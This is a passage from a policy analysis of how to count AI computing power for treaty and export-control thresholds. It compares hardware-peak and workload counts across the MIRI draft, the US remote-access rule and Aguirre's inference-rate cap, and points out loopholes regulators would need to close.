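TPP totals and the MIRI draft add up the processors with no discount for the network. This overstates what a cluster with slow links can do, but usually by much less than CTP's coefficients imply. When INTELLECT-1 was trained over the internet on three continents, its chips spent 17 percent of their time waiting in the most spread-out arrangement. CTP would have cut the total for 1,024 processors by 65 percent, even with fast links.

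CTP's link test is also badly out of date. Its standard for a fast link was 20 megabytes per second, and a single 400 Gbit/s port on an H100 server carries 2,500 times that. Even the internet connections between INTELLECT-1's American sites reached 25 times the standard. A modern discount would need new numbers every few years.

A discount based on the share of time that chips spend working would depend on a setting in the training software, but the guide lists independence from software among the things an export score needs. INTELLECT-1's servers trained for 38 minutes and then exchanged results for almost eight, so they were working 83 percent of the time. If they had exchanged results a fifth as often, the same hardware would have been working about 96 percent of the time.

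Discounted scores also can't be added across sites. Two separate clusters of 512 equal processors would each count as 207 under CTP, or 413 together, but they would count as 360 if their owner joined them with fast links. A treaty body that received a score from every site could add them to find a country's total computing power if the scores were plain sums, but not if they were discounted.

A safety limit therefore does better to account for slow links in its definition of a system. Once a rule treats machines as one system, it should add up their calculations per second in full.

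### The MIRI limit in chips

Scher and colleagues set two limits for clusters outside monitored facilities, and a cluster that exceeds either one must be monitored. One is a speed of 16 H100-equivalents, which they also write as 15,824 trillion FP16 operations per second or a TPP of 253,184. The other is 1,280 gigabytes (GB) of accelerator memory, the amount in sixteen 80 GB H100s.

The draft uses the number 15,824 with two meanings. It is the TPP of one H100 (989 trillion operations per second × 16 bits) and also the combined speed of sixteen H100s in trillions of operations per second (989 × 16 chips). Someone who confused the two would set the limit at one chip instead of sixteen, or the reverse.

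The draft doesn't show the arithmetic behind its examples of clusters above the limit. The table gives calculations based on the manufacturers' ratings for three of them (the H100 servers, the GB200 rack and 32 of Google's TPU v6e chips) and adds three other cases.

| Machines | FP16 rate (trillions per second) | H100-equivalents | Memory (GB) | Above which limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two eight-chip H100 servers | 15,824 | 16 | 1,280 | Neither |
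| Three eight-chip H100 servers | 23,736 | 24 | 1,920 | Both |
| One GB200 NVL72 rack | 180,000 | 182 | About 13,400 | Both |
| 32 TPU v6e chips | 29,376 | 30 | 1,024 | Speed |
| 14 H20 chips | 2,072 | 2.1 | 1,344 | Memory |
| The university's 8 H100s and 16 A100s (80 GB version) | 12,904 | 13 | 1,920 | Memory |

Two eight-chip H100 servers are exactly at both limits, and the draft doesn't make clear whether they need monitoring. It requires monitoring for clusters "greater than" 16 H100-equivalents but describes exempt clusters as having "less than" 16. Rounding could also determine whether they are covered, because at an FP8 score of 15,832 per H100, sixteen of them total 253,312, which exceeds the limit by 128. Since eight-chip servers are common, the drafters should move the limit slightly away from a multiple of eight.

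Without the memory limit, an owner could keep 106 H20s unmonitored, because each does only 148 trillion FP16 operations per second. Because the H20 has a 20 percent advantage over the H100 in inference, those chips could serve as many users as 127 H100s while counting as fewer than sixteen. With the memory limit, the owner could keep only thirteen H20s unmonitored.

How much the memory limit hinders distributed training depends on how large a model fits within it. Conventional training needs roughly 16 bytes of memory per weight, to store the weight itself, its latest correction and the records used to calculate later corrections. The 1,280 GB limit is enough for a model with 80 billion weights, not counting the memory needed for intermediate results. Covenant-72B, which volunteers trained over the internet, would need 1,152 GB on the same basis. The limit is therefore barely low enough to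 hinder the training of a model that people have already trained this way, and developers can save accelerator memory by moving some of the data to a server's ordinary memory.

The memory limit restricts running large models even less. A trained model stored in 8-bit numbers takes one byte per weight, so 1,280 GB can hold 1.28 trillion weights.

It also has side effects that the speed limit doesn't. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but 141 GB of memory, so an owner could keep sixteen H100s but only nine H200s. The university with two old A100 servers would have to declare them, even though the university is well under the speed limit. If its A100s were the older 40 GB version, its total memory would be exactly 1,280 GB.

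### Twelve million TPP in chips

The American remote-access rule has a threshold of 12 million aggregate TPP and no memory limit. National Law Review converted the threshold into an equivalent amount of hardware, since BIS had not.

| Chip | TPP each | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
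| NVIDIA B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

News reports gave different chip counts for what was probably the same threshold. The Vanguard USA (2026), citing TechCrunch, put it at about 750 H100s or H200s, and the newsletter ChinaTalk at roughly 760 H100s. Voice of America reported about 330 advanced NVIDIA chips. It didn't name the model, but the count fits the B200, since the threshold of 12 million divided by a B200's 36,000 is about 333.

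The B300, a version of Blackwell Ultra, scores 54,000 only in FP4. In FP8 it scores 36,000, the same as the B200, so a customer who uses FP8 would reach the threshold with two thirds as much usable speed on B300s as on B200s.

The exact version of a chip matters when a total is near the threshold. National Law Review estimates that three GB300 racks stay just below the threshold of 12 million, but it uses a TPP of 54,000 per chip, which appears to be the rating of the B300 sold in eight-chip servers. The rack version has a TPP of 60,000, so three racks would total 13 million and exceed the threshold.

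Such differences won't matter for the largest deals. ChinaTalk reports that Oracle cancelled a planned lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent shortly before the rule came out. If those chips were only as fast as H100s, the lease would have been about 130 times the threshold.

The rescinded AI Diffusion Rule's limit on small orders applied per calendar year, according to Mondaq, so a recipient could have taken 1,700 H100s in December and another 1,700 a few weeks later. The new threshold does not reset each year, because it applies to the computing power a data centre provides, regardless of when the chips arrived.

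### Mixed chips

When chips of different generations share a job, the faster ones may have to wait for the slower ones. If the university gave each of its 24 chips an equal share of a training run, the H100s would finish first and wait for the A100s. The system would then do at most 24 × 312 = 7,488 trillion operations per second, 58 percent of the plain sum. An engineer could avoid most of this loss by giving each H100 about three times as much work as an A100.

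For computers with both vector and ordinary processors, the Bureau of Industry and Security's guide tells exporters to add the two contributions. If the processors "cannot be effectively mixed", the exporter uses only the larger contribution. A safety limit shouldn't include that exception, because owners would have an incentive to claim that their chips don't work well together, and whether the claim was true would depend on their software.

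The total also depends on the number format used for each chip. Suppose a cluster has 100 H100s and 100 Blackwell Ultras. If each chip is counted in its best format, the H100s add 1.6 million TPP and the Blackwell Ultras add 6 million, for a total of 7.6 million. A job run entirely in FP8 could use only 5.6 million, and one run in FP4 could use 6 million because the H100 has no FP4 circuits. The higher total is still a sensible ceiling, since the owner can run separate jobs on the two kinds of chip and the regulator does not have to work out which formats a job will use.

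### Spares and broken chips

Data centres keep spare machines to replace those that fail. The APP guide leaves out spares that the user's programs can't reach, and the MIRI draft counts even broken chips until inspectors certify their destruction.

Suppose a firm has 1,050 H100s, 50 of which are spares. Its total is 9.9 × 10^17 FLOP/s without the spares, just under Aguirre's reporting threshold of 10^18, and 1.04 × 10^18 with them. The guide's approach is reasonable for an exporter who sells a machine with the spares locked. It would be risky in a safety limit, because an owner who controls the machines could switch on the spares after an inspection.

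Broken chips should count toward the total, even though this seems harsh, because otherwise an owner could write off a thousand working chips as faulty and move them somewhere else. A regulator could still leave out spares kept under an inspector's seal, since using them would mean breaking the seal.

The guide also covers computers that the manufacturer can speed up for an extra fee. It rates them at their speed when shipped, provided that only the manufacturer or its agent can unlock the higher speed, and rates them again after an upgrade. A treaty could use the same rule if manufacturers reported every upgrade. Otherwise it should use the unlocked speed from the start.

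### Ordinary processors

Servers also contain central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that run most software. CPUs add little to the total in a typical AI server, but some now have circuits for the same matrix arithmetic as AI chips. A rule that counted only graphics chips and dedicated AI accelerators would be simpler, but it could miss the supercomputer LineShine, which has more than 22,000 nodes built on such CPUs. Each CPU has a peak of 60.3 trillion FP64 operations per second, close to an H100's 67 trillion, and the whole machine reaches about 2.7 × 10^18.

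APP excludes processors that can only do support work, such as running a disk drive or a video display. It wouldn't exclude an H100 just because earlier chips of its kind were made for graphics. Scher and colleagues similarly count any chips that an owner could configure to train or run AI.

Such a broad test can include machines nobody is worried about. The drafters say that a few old gaming consoles wouldn't take anyone over their limit. But a gaming café with 81 computers, each with a 16 GB graphics card, would have 1,296 GB of memory in one building. If an inspector decided that graphics cards count as AI chips, which the draft's definition permits, the café would need to move into a monitored facility.

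One solution would be to ignore chips below a minimum speed unless they are linked to work together. The draft already suggests a similar threshold for sales, with governments making reasonable efforts to monitor purchases of more than one H100-equivalent.

### Machines with several customers

If a data centre rents its chips to many customers, the regulator can count all the chips on the site or only those that one party can use. The American rule counts only the chips that covered companies, such as those headquartered in China, can use. A data centre can therefore cross the threshold without installing anything. If it has 2,000 H100s and provides 700 of them to covered companies, the total is 11.1 million TPP. If those companies later rent another 100, the total rises to 12.7 million. National Law Review notes that such a change can mean chips already in place newly require authorisation.

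Measuring the part is harder than measuring the site, because a cloud company may promise the same chips to several customers and rely on their not all using them at once. Suppose a site has 1,000 H100s and two covered companies each have a contract for up to 600. Adding the contracts gives 1,200 chips, more than the site has. Adding the companies' average use might give 600, or 9.5 million TPP, which is below the threshold. But on a busy day they could take over the whole site and use 15.8 million. If the rule combines the two customers, the figure to count is

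covered capacity = min(capacity of the site, sum of what the contracts allow).

The operator could lower this figure by setting a firm joint cap in its software, but a regulator would need a way to confirm that the cap was always on.

Another difficulty is that law firms describe the rule's exemption for recommendation systems, which rank products or videos for users, differently. WilmerHale writes that it applies when a data centre provides computing power only for such a system, while Holland & Knight describes it as exempting the computing power used exclusively for one. Suppose a Chinese company uses 900 H100s to recommend videos and 100 to run a chatbot. All 1,000 chips, totalling 15.8 million TPP, might count under WilmerHale's description, but only the chatbot's 100 chips, totalling 1.6 million TPP, would count under Holland & Knight's.

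Some sellers have warned cloud companies that they will lose their supply of chips if they rent any of their capacity to Chinese firms, according to Mint's *Nvidia chip buyers told to rule out Chinese firms as customers*. NVIDIA's earlier policy was to refuse customers who rented more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. The new warnings go much further than the rule requires, but a seller that enforces them doesn't have to rely on a data centre's calculation of how much capacity each customer uses.

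A safety limit needs to count the whole site at least once, as the operator's own capacity. Each customer may have only a few hundred chips, but the operator can end or break the contracts and use every chip for one model. Counting each customer's share is still useful for finding someone who splits a large rental among several operators.

Some customers buy a model's answers instead of time on chips, so they have no specific share of the hardware to list. One chip may serve hundreds of them at once, and a customer's next question may go to a different building. Holland & Knight quote BIS as saying that the American rule also covers access for a non-Chinese customer who then provides certain AI models to a Chinese company. To work out how much of the 12 million TPP that company is using, the data centre would have to estimate the computation behind the answers the company receives.

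## Counting from the running AI instead of the hardware

A data centre's hardware count stays the same even when its chips are idle. A drafter who cares more about the AI than the machines could instead count the operations a running AI system performs each second.

Ansari's survey of ways to regulate AI in use, *Beyond Training* (2026), gives a reason to count from the running AI. Developers can get better results from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or attempt a problem many times. A capability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training may then need only 10^24, and thresholds on training compute don't count the extra computation. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. That would cover both kinds of compute, but it measures totals, not calculations per second.

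### Aguirre's four definitions

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would cap the "compute rate of AI model outputs" at 10^20 FLOP/s. He builds up to this rate in four steps:

1. The compute causal graph of an output is the set of digital computations whose results, if changed, could have changed the output. It includes running the model, training it and preparing its data. If another AI produced some of that data, its computation counts too, and so on back to the point where a human made a significant change to the input.
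2. Training compute is the total computation in the causal graph of a neural network.
3. Output compute is the total computation in the causal graph of one output, including the training compute of every network involved.
4. The inference compute rate is the rate at which output compute changes over a series of outputs. Aguirre also describes it as the computation used to produce the next output, divided by the time between outputs.

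Aguirre wants to count any earlier computation that could have affected the output through a physical path, unless there is a clear reason to think it had no effect.

Suppose a model took 10^25 FLOP to train and uses 2 × 10^11 FLOP to write each token. The first token's output compute is 10^25 plus 2 × 10^11 FLOP. The second token depends on the first, so its output compute is another 2 × 10^11 FLOP higher. Subtracting the first total from the second removes the training compute and leaves 2 × 10^11 FLOP. If the tokens come a hundredth of a second apart, the rate is 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

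Subtracting one output's compute from the next's works only when each output builds on the last. If a model gives two users unrelated answers of the same length, both answers have the same output compute, so the difference is zero no matter how much computation the chips did. A law should therefore use Aguirre's second description, computation for the next output divided by time.

For one network running steadily, Aguirre treats the rate as roughly the total speed of the cluster it runs on. He equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or about 100 of NVIDIA's B200s. The H100 count matches that chip's peak speed in FP16, and the B200 count matches that chip's peak in FP4, so he appears to have changed number formats between the two. Neither count allows for time the chips spend waiting.

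### Operations per token

The usual estimate of a language model's computation starts with its active weights, the ones it uses for a given token. Each takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or two operations, per token.

The model also compares each token with the earlier ones in the text, a step called attention, and this takes longer as the text grows. *Efficiency-Effectiveness Reranking FLOPs for LLM-based Rerankers* (2025) gives a formula with both parts:

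operations per token ≈ 2 × N + 4 × L × n × d

N is the number of active weights, L is the number of layers, n is the number of tokens so far, and d is the width of the attention step, meaning how many numbers represent each token there. The 4 comes from two matrix multiplications, each of which needs a multiplication and an addition.

The table uses a hypothetical model with 100 billion active weights, 100 layers and a width of 10,000, writing 100 tokens a second for one user. It shows the model's computing rate and how many such streams fit under a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s.

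| Length of text so far | Operations per token | Rate of one stream (FLOP/s) | Streams under 10^20 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very short | 2 × 10^11 | 2 × 10^13 | 5 million |
| 10,000 tokens | 2.4 × 10^11 | 2.4 × 10^13 | 4.2 million |
| 100,000 tokens | 6 × 10^11 | 6 × 10^13 | 1.7 million |
| 1 million tokens | 4.2 × 10^12 | 4.2 × 10^14 | 240,000 |

This count covers only the operations the model needs, so the hardware's peak must be higher. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a system in which each server of eight H100s generated 22,300 tokens per second. With 37 billion active weights, that takes 1.65 × 10^15 operations per second, excluding attention, or 21 percent of the server's FP16 peak. At that efficiency, a cap of 10^20 operations per second on the workload would permit about 485,000 H100s, while the same cap on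 the hardware's peak would permit about 101,000.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) compares several published formulas for counting a model's calculations and finds that they differ mainly in how they treat attention. A language model normally compares each token only with earlier ones, so about half of the possible comparisons are unused. Only some formulas include that half in the count.

Counting the blank half of the attention matrix can nearly double the result. *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* (2024) describes a run in which 128 H100s took 77 seconds to read a million tokens with Llama 3, a model with 405 billion weights. The weights accounted for 8.1 × 10^17 operations and attention for 4.1 × 10^18, excluding the blank half. The rate was therefore about 6.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, half of the chips' combined FP16 peak. Including the blank half would raise the figure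 to 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, although the chips did the same work.

Newer designs may not fit the formula. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that with a million tokens of text, the larger V4 model needs only 27 percent as many operations per token as its predecessor, despite having more active weights. The figure is in "equivalent FP8" operations, so the developer has already converted between number formats. A regulator would need to set that conversion itself and approve a formula for each new design.

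### One system or five million

Whether the invented model's 5 million streams count as one system or as 5 million systems determines what the cap does.

If each stream counts as a separate system, the cap has no practical effect. One stream would have to generate 500 million tokens a second to reach 10^20 FLOP/s. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reports a top speed of 383.7 tokens a second for one user on servers with NVIDIA's B300 chips. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active weights, so that stream uses about 3.8 × 10^13 FLOP/s, less than one two-millionth of the cap.

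If all the streams are one system, the operator is exactly at the cap and can't add another. It could only trade the number of streams against their speed or the model's size, for example by switching to 50 million streams at ten tokens a second, or to 500,000 streams of a model with ten times as many active weights.

Aguirre's definition permits both readings because he doesn't say what counts as a "series of outputs". The rate is 2 × 10^13 if the series is one conversation, where tokens are ten milliseconds apart, and 10^20 if it is the whole cluster's output, where a token appears every two nanoseconds. His approximation that the rate equals the cluster's speed fits only the second reading. But if the streams are conversations with unrelated users, the causal graph supports the first, since changing one answer wouldn't change another.

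Elsewhere in the essay he applies the limit to an AI system "of connected neural networks and other software". Under that wording, 5 million agents working on one project count together, but agents serving 5 million separate customers don't. As with OpenAI's agents, though, the safer default is to add up all of an operator's streams, unless the operator can show that some are isolated and that it can't quickly reassign their chips.

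### Hard cases

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for counting the development cost and total compute of an AI system. It doesn't discuss the speed of a running model, but several of the principles help with the cases below. The most useful is to count all the work a developer actually does, even if the final result could in theory have been reached without it.

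A mixture-of-experts model has many groups of weights, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, but only 49 billion are active for each token, so counting all of them would give a figure 33 times as high. A limit on operations should count only the active weights, because the idle experts do no arithmetic. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) points out that a server with many users may still have to load nearly all the weights, since different tokens use different experts. That affects memory traffic, but not the number of operations per token.

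Many operators speed up text generation with draft tokens. A small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them together and discards any wrong guesses. This saves time because the large model reads its weights from memory only once for the whole group. If the invented model checks four tokens at a time and keeps two, it does twice as much arithmetic for each token the user sees. Its rate is then 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s, plus the small model's rate. The discarded tokens belong in the total under the principle of counting work done. They also belong in Aguirre's causal graph, because a different result from the check could have changed the answer.

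Aguirre disagrees with Casper and colleagues about other discarded work. Under Aguirre's rules, if a developer trains several models and a person chooses which to keep, the computation used to train the rejected models doesn't count toward the total for the one that is kept. Casper and colleagues argue that leaving out discarded branches lets developers manipulate the count. Their view is safer for measuring a rate, because otherwise a company could generate a hundred answers at once, pay someone to pick the best and report only a hundredth of the computation.

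When several models call one another, the count has to cover the whole system. If the invented model directs 50 helpers, each with 10 billion active weights and writing 200 tokens a second, the helpers together use 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, ten times as much as the model itself. If another company runs the helpers, the developer may not know how much computation they use. Casper and colleagues would allow an estimate based on the market price of computing. At $2 an hour for an H100, one cent buys 18 seconds, or at most 1.8 × 10^16 FLOP in FP16. The actual amount should be lower unless the provider sells at a loss or pays less for its chips.

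Tools are harder to count. An AI agent could ask a supercomputer to run an hour-long climate simulation and then write a paragraph about the results. The simulation is in the paragraph's causal graph, so nearly all of the measured rate would come from ordinary scientific software. But a drafter can't exempt every tool, because some tools contain neural networks. One compromise is to count any neural network the agent starts and leave out other software, though this would miss a program that tests billions of designs by brute force. A web page the agent reads adds little to the measured rate, because only the work of fetching it happens between outputs.

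Long pauses create a loophole. Suppose a cluster works at 10^21 FLOP/s for six minutes and the operator holds back the answer until an hour after the previous one. The total is 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, and dividing by an hour gives exactly 10^20 FLOP/s, although the cluster ran at ten times that speed. A rule can close the loophole by measuring over a fixed period, whenever the outputs appear:

counted rate = most operations in any period of T seconds ÷ T.

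With T set at ten seconds, the cluster would count as 10^21. The operator would also have to count operations when the chips do them. In the Llama example, the chips worked for over a minute before the user saw any output, so a meter that recorded only finished tokens would have shown nothing during that time.

Some models may keep training while they run. Training between two outputs then adds to the second one's output compute, so the cancellation in Aguirre's definition no longer holds. If the invented model learned from every token it wrote, training would add six operations per weight to the usual two, bringing the rate to 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores, can take more. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard method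 in which one model writes answers, three others help assess them, and two of the four then learn from the result. If all four are the same size, this takes about 20 operations per weight for each token.

Continuous training also changes whether the 5 million streams count as one system. If a shared model learns from all its conversations, each later answer depends on all the earlier ones, so all the answers belong to the same causal graph. The streams are then one system, even if the customers have no connection to one another.

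If a safety filter uses a second model with 10 billion active weights to check each token for dangerous content, it adds 10 percent to the rate. Aguirre's definition includes the filter because it can change the output. Casper and colleagues would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, if the developer gives an auditable justification and the work doesn't make the AI more capable. The exemption makes sense for a rate cap too, since an operator near the limit could otherwise gain capacity by removing its filter.

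Of their principles, the exemption for the cost of producing free, openly available resources matters least here. Training that someone else did in the past isn't part of the current rate, and running a free model takes as many operations as running a purchased one of the same design.

### Comparing the two counts

| | Hardware count | Workload count |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see the data | Chip makers, sellers, data-centre owners and visiting inspectors | Mainly the company running the model |
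| How to understate it | Hide chips or move them elsewhere | Misstate the active weights, leave out drafts and helpers, or bypass the meter |
| What it limits | What the machines could do | What the AI does during the measured period |

Much of the information needed for a workload count already exists. Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all meter the tokens in each request, with separate figures for hidden reasoning and for text whose processing results they had already stored. Companies need these numbers to bill customers. But a regulator can't convert tokens into operations without knowing the number of active weights and details of the model's design. Ansari found no major provider that shows outsiders which experts a request used, how much energy it took or how much work went into draft tokens.

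A dishonest operator could therefore report the right number of tokens and still halve its declared rate by reporting half the number of active weights. Aguirre wants each output to eventually carry cryptographic proof of the FLOP and FLOP/s used. Ansari estimates that hardware-backed certificates for individual outputs are roughly five to ten years away. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy more than counting chips does.

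Standards would help honest operators, at least. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, has called on standards bodies to write common rules for tracking computation. In 2025, Casper and colleagues knew of only two published sets of guidelines, one from an industry group and the other a European Commission draft. They propose an itemised, auditable report. For a running system, the report could list each model with its active weights, the tokens it read, wrote and discarded, any training it did, and its busiest period.

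Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces DeepSeek's figures for 24 hours in February 2025, which show how much the choice of count can matter. DeepSeek served its models on an average of 1,814 H800s, a version of the H100 with the same FP16 speed, with a combined peak rate of 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The models generated 168 billion tokens and read 608 billion, but 342 billion of the tokens read needed little new computation because DeepSeek had stored the results. At 37 billion active weights, processing the remaining tokens took an average of about 3.7 × 10^17 FLOP/s, excluding attention. The service was well above Aguirre's reporting threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s by the hardware count and probably below it by the workload count.

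DeepSeek also moved chips from serving users to research and training at night. A count that covered only the public service would have fallen during those hours, even though the chips were still working.

The workload count is better than peak hardware speed for comparing how fast different chips run a model for one user. LMSYS calculates that a B300's peak in FP4 is 45.6 times an H20's in FP8. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro generated text for a single user only 1.42 times as fast on B300s as on H20s, and the workload rates differ by the same factor. However, a workload count taken with one user greatly understates what a server can do for many. A server with eight H20s generated 271 tokens a second for one user, while each server in a system tuned for many users generated 4,670 in total. An operator could pass an inspection with the one-user setup and then switch to the many-user one.

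The main limit should therefore apply to the hardware's peak, which also covers whatever the operator decides to run next. Casper and colleagues recommend independent thresholds for cost and compute, so that each can catch cases the other misses, and a drafter could likewise set independent limits for hardware and workload. But if both limits used the same number and counting method, the workload limit would add nothing for a system on one owner's machines, because a workload can't exceed the peak of the hardware it runs on.

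Counting from the running AI would matter for a system spread across several owners, each with hardware below the limit. Aguirre would apply his caps to companies that create or host models, not to end users, so the law would also have to cover whoever directs such a system.

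## Setting the number and revising it

A speed limit only delays training, so a drafter choosing the number has to decide how long the delay should be. The table gives training times under five proposed limits, calculated as total operations ÷ (rate × utilisation), assuming 16-bit numbers and 40 percent utilisation.

| Speed limit | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
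|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s (MIRI draft) | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
| 10^17 FLOP/s (Miotti, licence) | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 790 years |
| 10^18 FLOP/s (Aguirre, reports) | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 10^19 FLOP/s (Miotti, ban) | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10^20 FLOP/s (Aguirre, ban) | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |

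MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the reasoning behind the draft treaty's numbers. It puts the time for sixteen H100s to reach 10^24 FLOP at 730 days, not five years. This figure matches the draft's assumption of 8-bit numbers and 50 percent utilisation. Drafters should plan for the shorter time because leading companies already train in FP8.

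The MIRI draft has three limits on total computation, and sixteen unmonitored chips would reach them at very different times:

- **10^24 FLOP**, above which the draft bans training, would take between two and five years.
- **10^23 FLOP**, above which it bans post-training (further training of a finished model), would take between 73 days and six months.
- **10^22 FLOP**, above which a developer must declare a training run and get approval, would take between 7 and 18 days.

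The speed limit therefore does little to enforce the lowest threshold. Tightening it wouldn't help much, because the limit would have to be a sixth of one H100's speed for 10^22 FLOP to take two years.

The post-training threshold may be the most tempting one to violate. The draft lets people keep using and further training existing models, even those that took more than 10^24 FLOP to build. A violator could skip the two-year run, start from a published model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, and pass the post-training limit in 73 days. Fully retraining the model's 120 billion weights would take about 1,900 GB of memory, more than the draft's limit of 1,280 GB. But some methods train a small set of extra weights and leave the originals unchanged, which takes far less memory.

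Aguirre sets the reporting tier at 10^25 FLOP in total and a speed of 10^18 FLOP/s, and the ban at 10^27 FLOP and 10^20 FLOP/s. In both tiers, reaching the total at the listed speed takes 10^7 seconds at full utilisation, or 290 days at 40 percent. However, Aguirre applies the 10^20 FLOP/s cap to running models, so 290 days is the minimum training time only if the law applies the same cap to the clusters that train them.

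### Reasons for the numbers

MIRI says nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a superintelligent AI. Scaling laws predict how a model's errors in guessing text decrease as training compute grows. They don't show when a model becomes dangerous, and they assume algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right choice is to brake. It therefore set the ban's threshold at 10^24 FLOP, below the training compute of some existing models, such as DeepSeek-R1, which it estimates took 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

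MIRI also expected one or two years to pass before any such treaty took effect, and better training methods would make a 10^24 model more capable by then, which is a reason to start with a low limit. However, a higher limit would be easier to enforce, because inspectors can find 100,000 chips more easily than 1,000. MIRI gave this little weight, though it admits that inspectors probably can't reliably monitor clusters as small as sixteen H100s.

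Aguirre gives less detailed reasons. His training cap of 10^27 calculations was above what any model that existed in March 2025 had used, and he says that a better understanding of scaling might justify a larger or smaller number. He also wants a speed cap to keep AI from operating too quickly, but he doesn't derive his figure of 10^20 calculations per second from any particular danger.

Governments have explained their thresholds even less. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024) points out that neither the United States nor the European Union justified its training threshold, which is 10^26 operations in the US and 10^25 in the EU. Executive Order 14110 also gave no reason for its cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second.

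The largest clusters of 2026 already exceed 10^20 FLOP/s. Tom's Hardware has reported on clusters of more than 100,000 accelerators. In FP16, 100,000 accelerators would peak at 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s with GB200 chips and 4 × 10^20 with Rubin chips. Adopting Aguirre's ban now would therefore require some owners to divide or switch off existing machines, whereas adopting it in early 2025 would mostly have restricted future construction.

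Another possible benchmark is the human brain. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. He saw a less than 10 percent chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s. One of his methods, which adds up the computation done by neurons and synapses, gave a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

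Estimates of how much computing a human brain needs vary too widely to settle where a limit belongs. Carlsmith's main figure is 10^15 FLOP/s, about what one H100 does in FP16. By that figure, the MIRI draft would let someone keep sixteen brains' worth of computing unmonitored, and Aguirre would ban anything above 100,000 brains' worth. If a brain instead needs 10^21 FLOP/s, Aguirre's ban would start at a tenth of one brain.

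Even an exact figure would not show how well the software uses the hardware. A language model with 100 billion active weights can write 100 tokens a second using 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, a fiftieth of Carlsmith's main figure. It writes far faster than any person but may still fail at things a child can do.

### Why a fixed number goes out of date

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a 2024 estimate that the computation needed falls by a factor of about three each year. Aguirre cites a factor of 2.5 for image recognition and says a compute limit wouldn't stay useful for long if the most capable AI systems improved as quickly.

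A more recent estimate is higher and much less certain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score. They then assumed that

C = k × ln(F) + b,

where C is a model's capability score, F is its training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because models within a family share a training method and differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer who wants the same capability a year later can therefore divide the training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

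The estimate is very sensitive to k, and each family had only four models. Using only the LLaMA 2 family gives a fourfold yearly gain, while using only LLaMA 3.1 gives a twentyfold one. Including statistical error widens the range, from no yearly gain to a fiftyfold one.

The table shows how these rates would affect the two-year delay in the MIRI draft. The last column gives the limit that would preserve the delay.

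| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to match a 10^24 model after one year | After two years | Limit needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 730 days | 730 days | 16 H100s |
| 3 times | 243 days | 81 days | 1.8 H100s |
| 6 times | 122 days | 20 days | 0.4 H100s |
| 50 times | 15 days | 7 hours | 0.006 H100s |

At the central rate, the limit would have to fall below a single H100 within two years. Ho and colleagues also estimate that if training compute were held constant, better algorithms would add about 0.3 points a year to the capability score. The best models had been gaining 0.55 points a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. By this estimate, progress would continue at more than half its previous rate if training compute were frozen.

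But these trends come from years in which developers were also using far more compute, and a cap might slow algorithmic progress. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period. The innovations they tested improved training efficiency by less than a factor of ten, and they estimate that other innovations added less than another factor of ten.

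They attribute most of the remaining gain to changes that help more as training runs grow. The largest was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which language models use today. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly low level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

If most progress is of this kind, someone with only sixteen chips would benefit less from new algorithms than the headline rates suggest. The evidence is limited because Gundlach and colleagues experimented on models with fewer than 30 million weights and extrapolated to large ones. Their study also covers only the years before reasoning models. However, *Mechanisms to Verify* warns that AI may automate much of the research on algorithms, which could make progress faster than any past trend.

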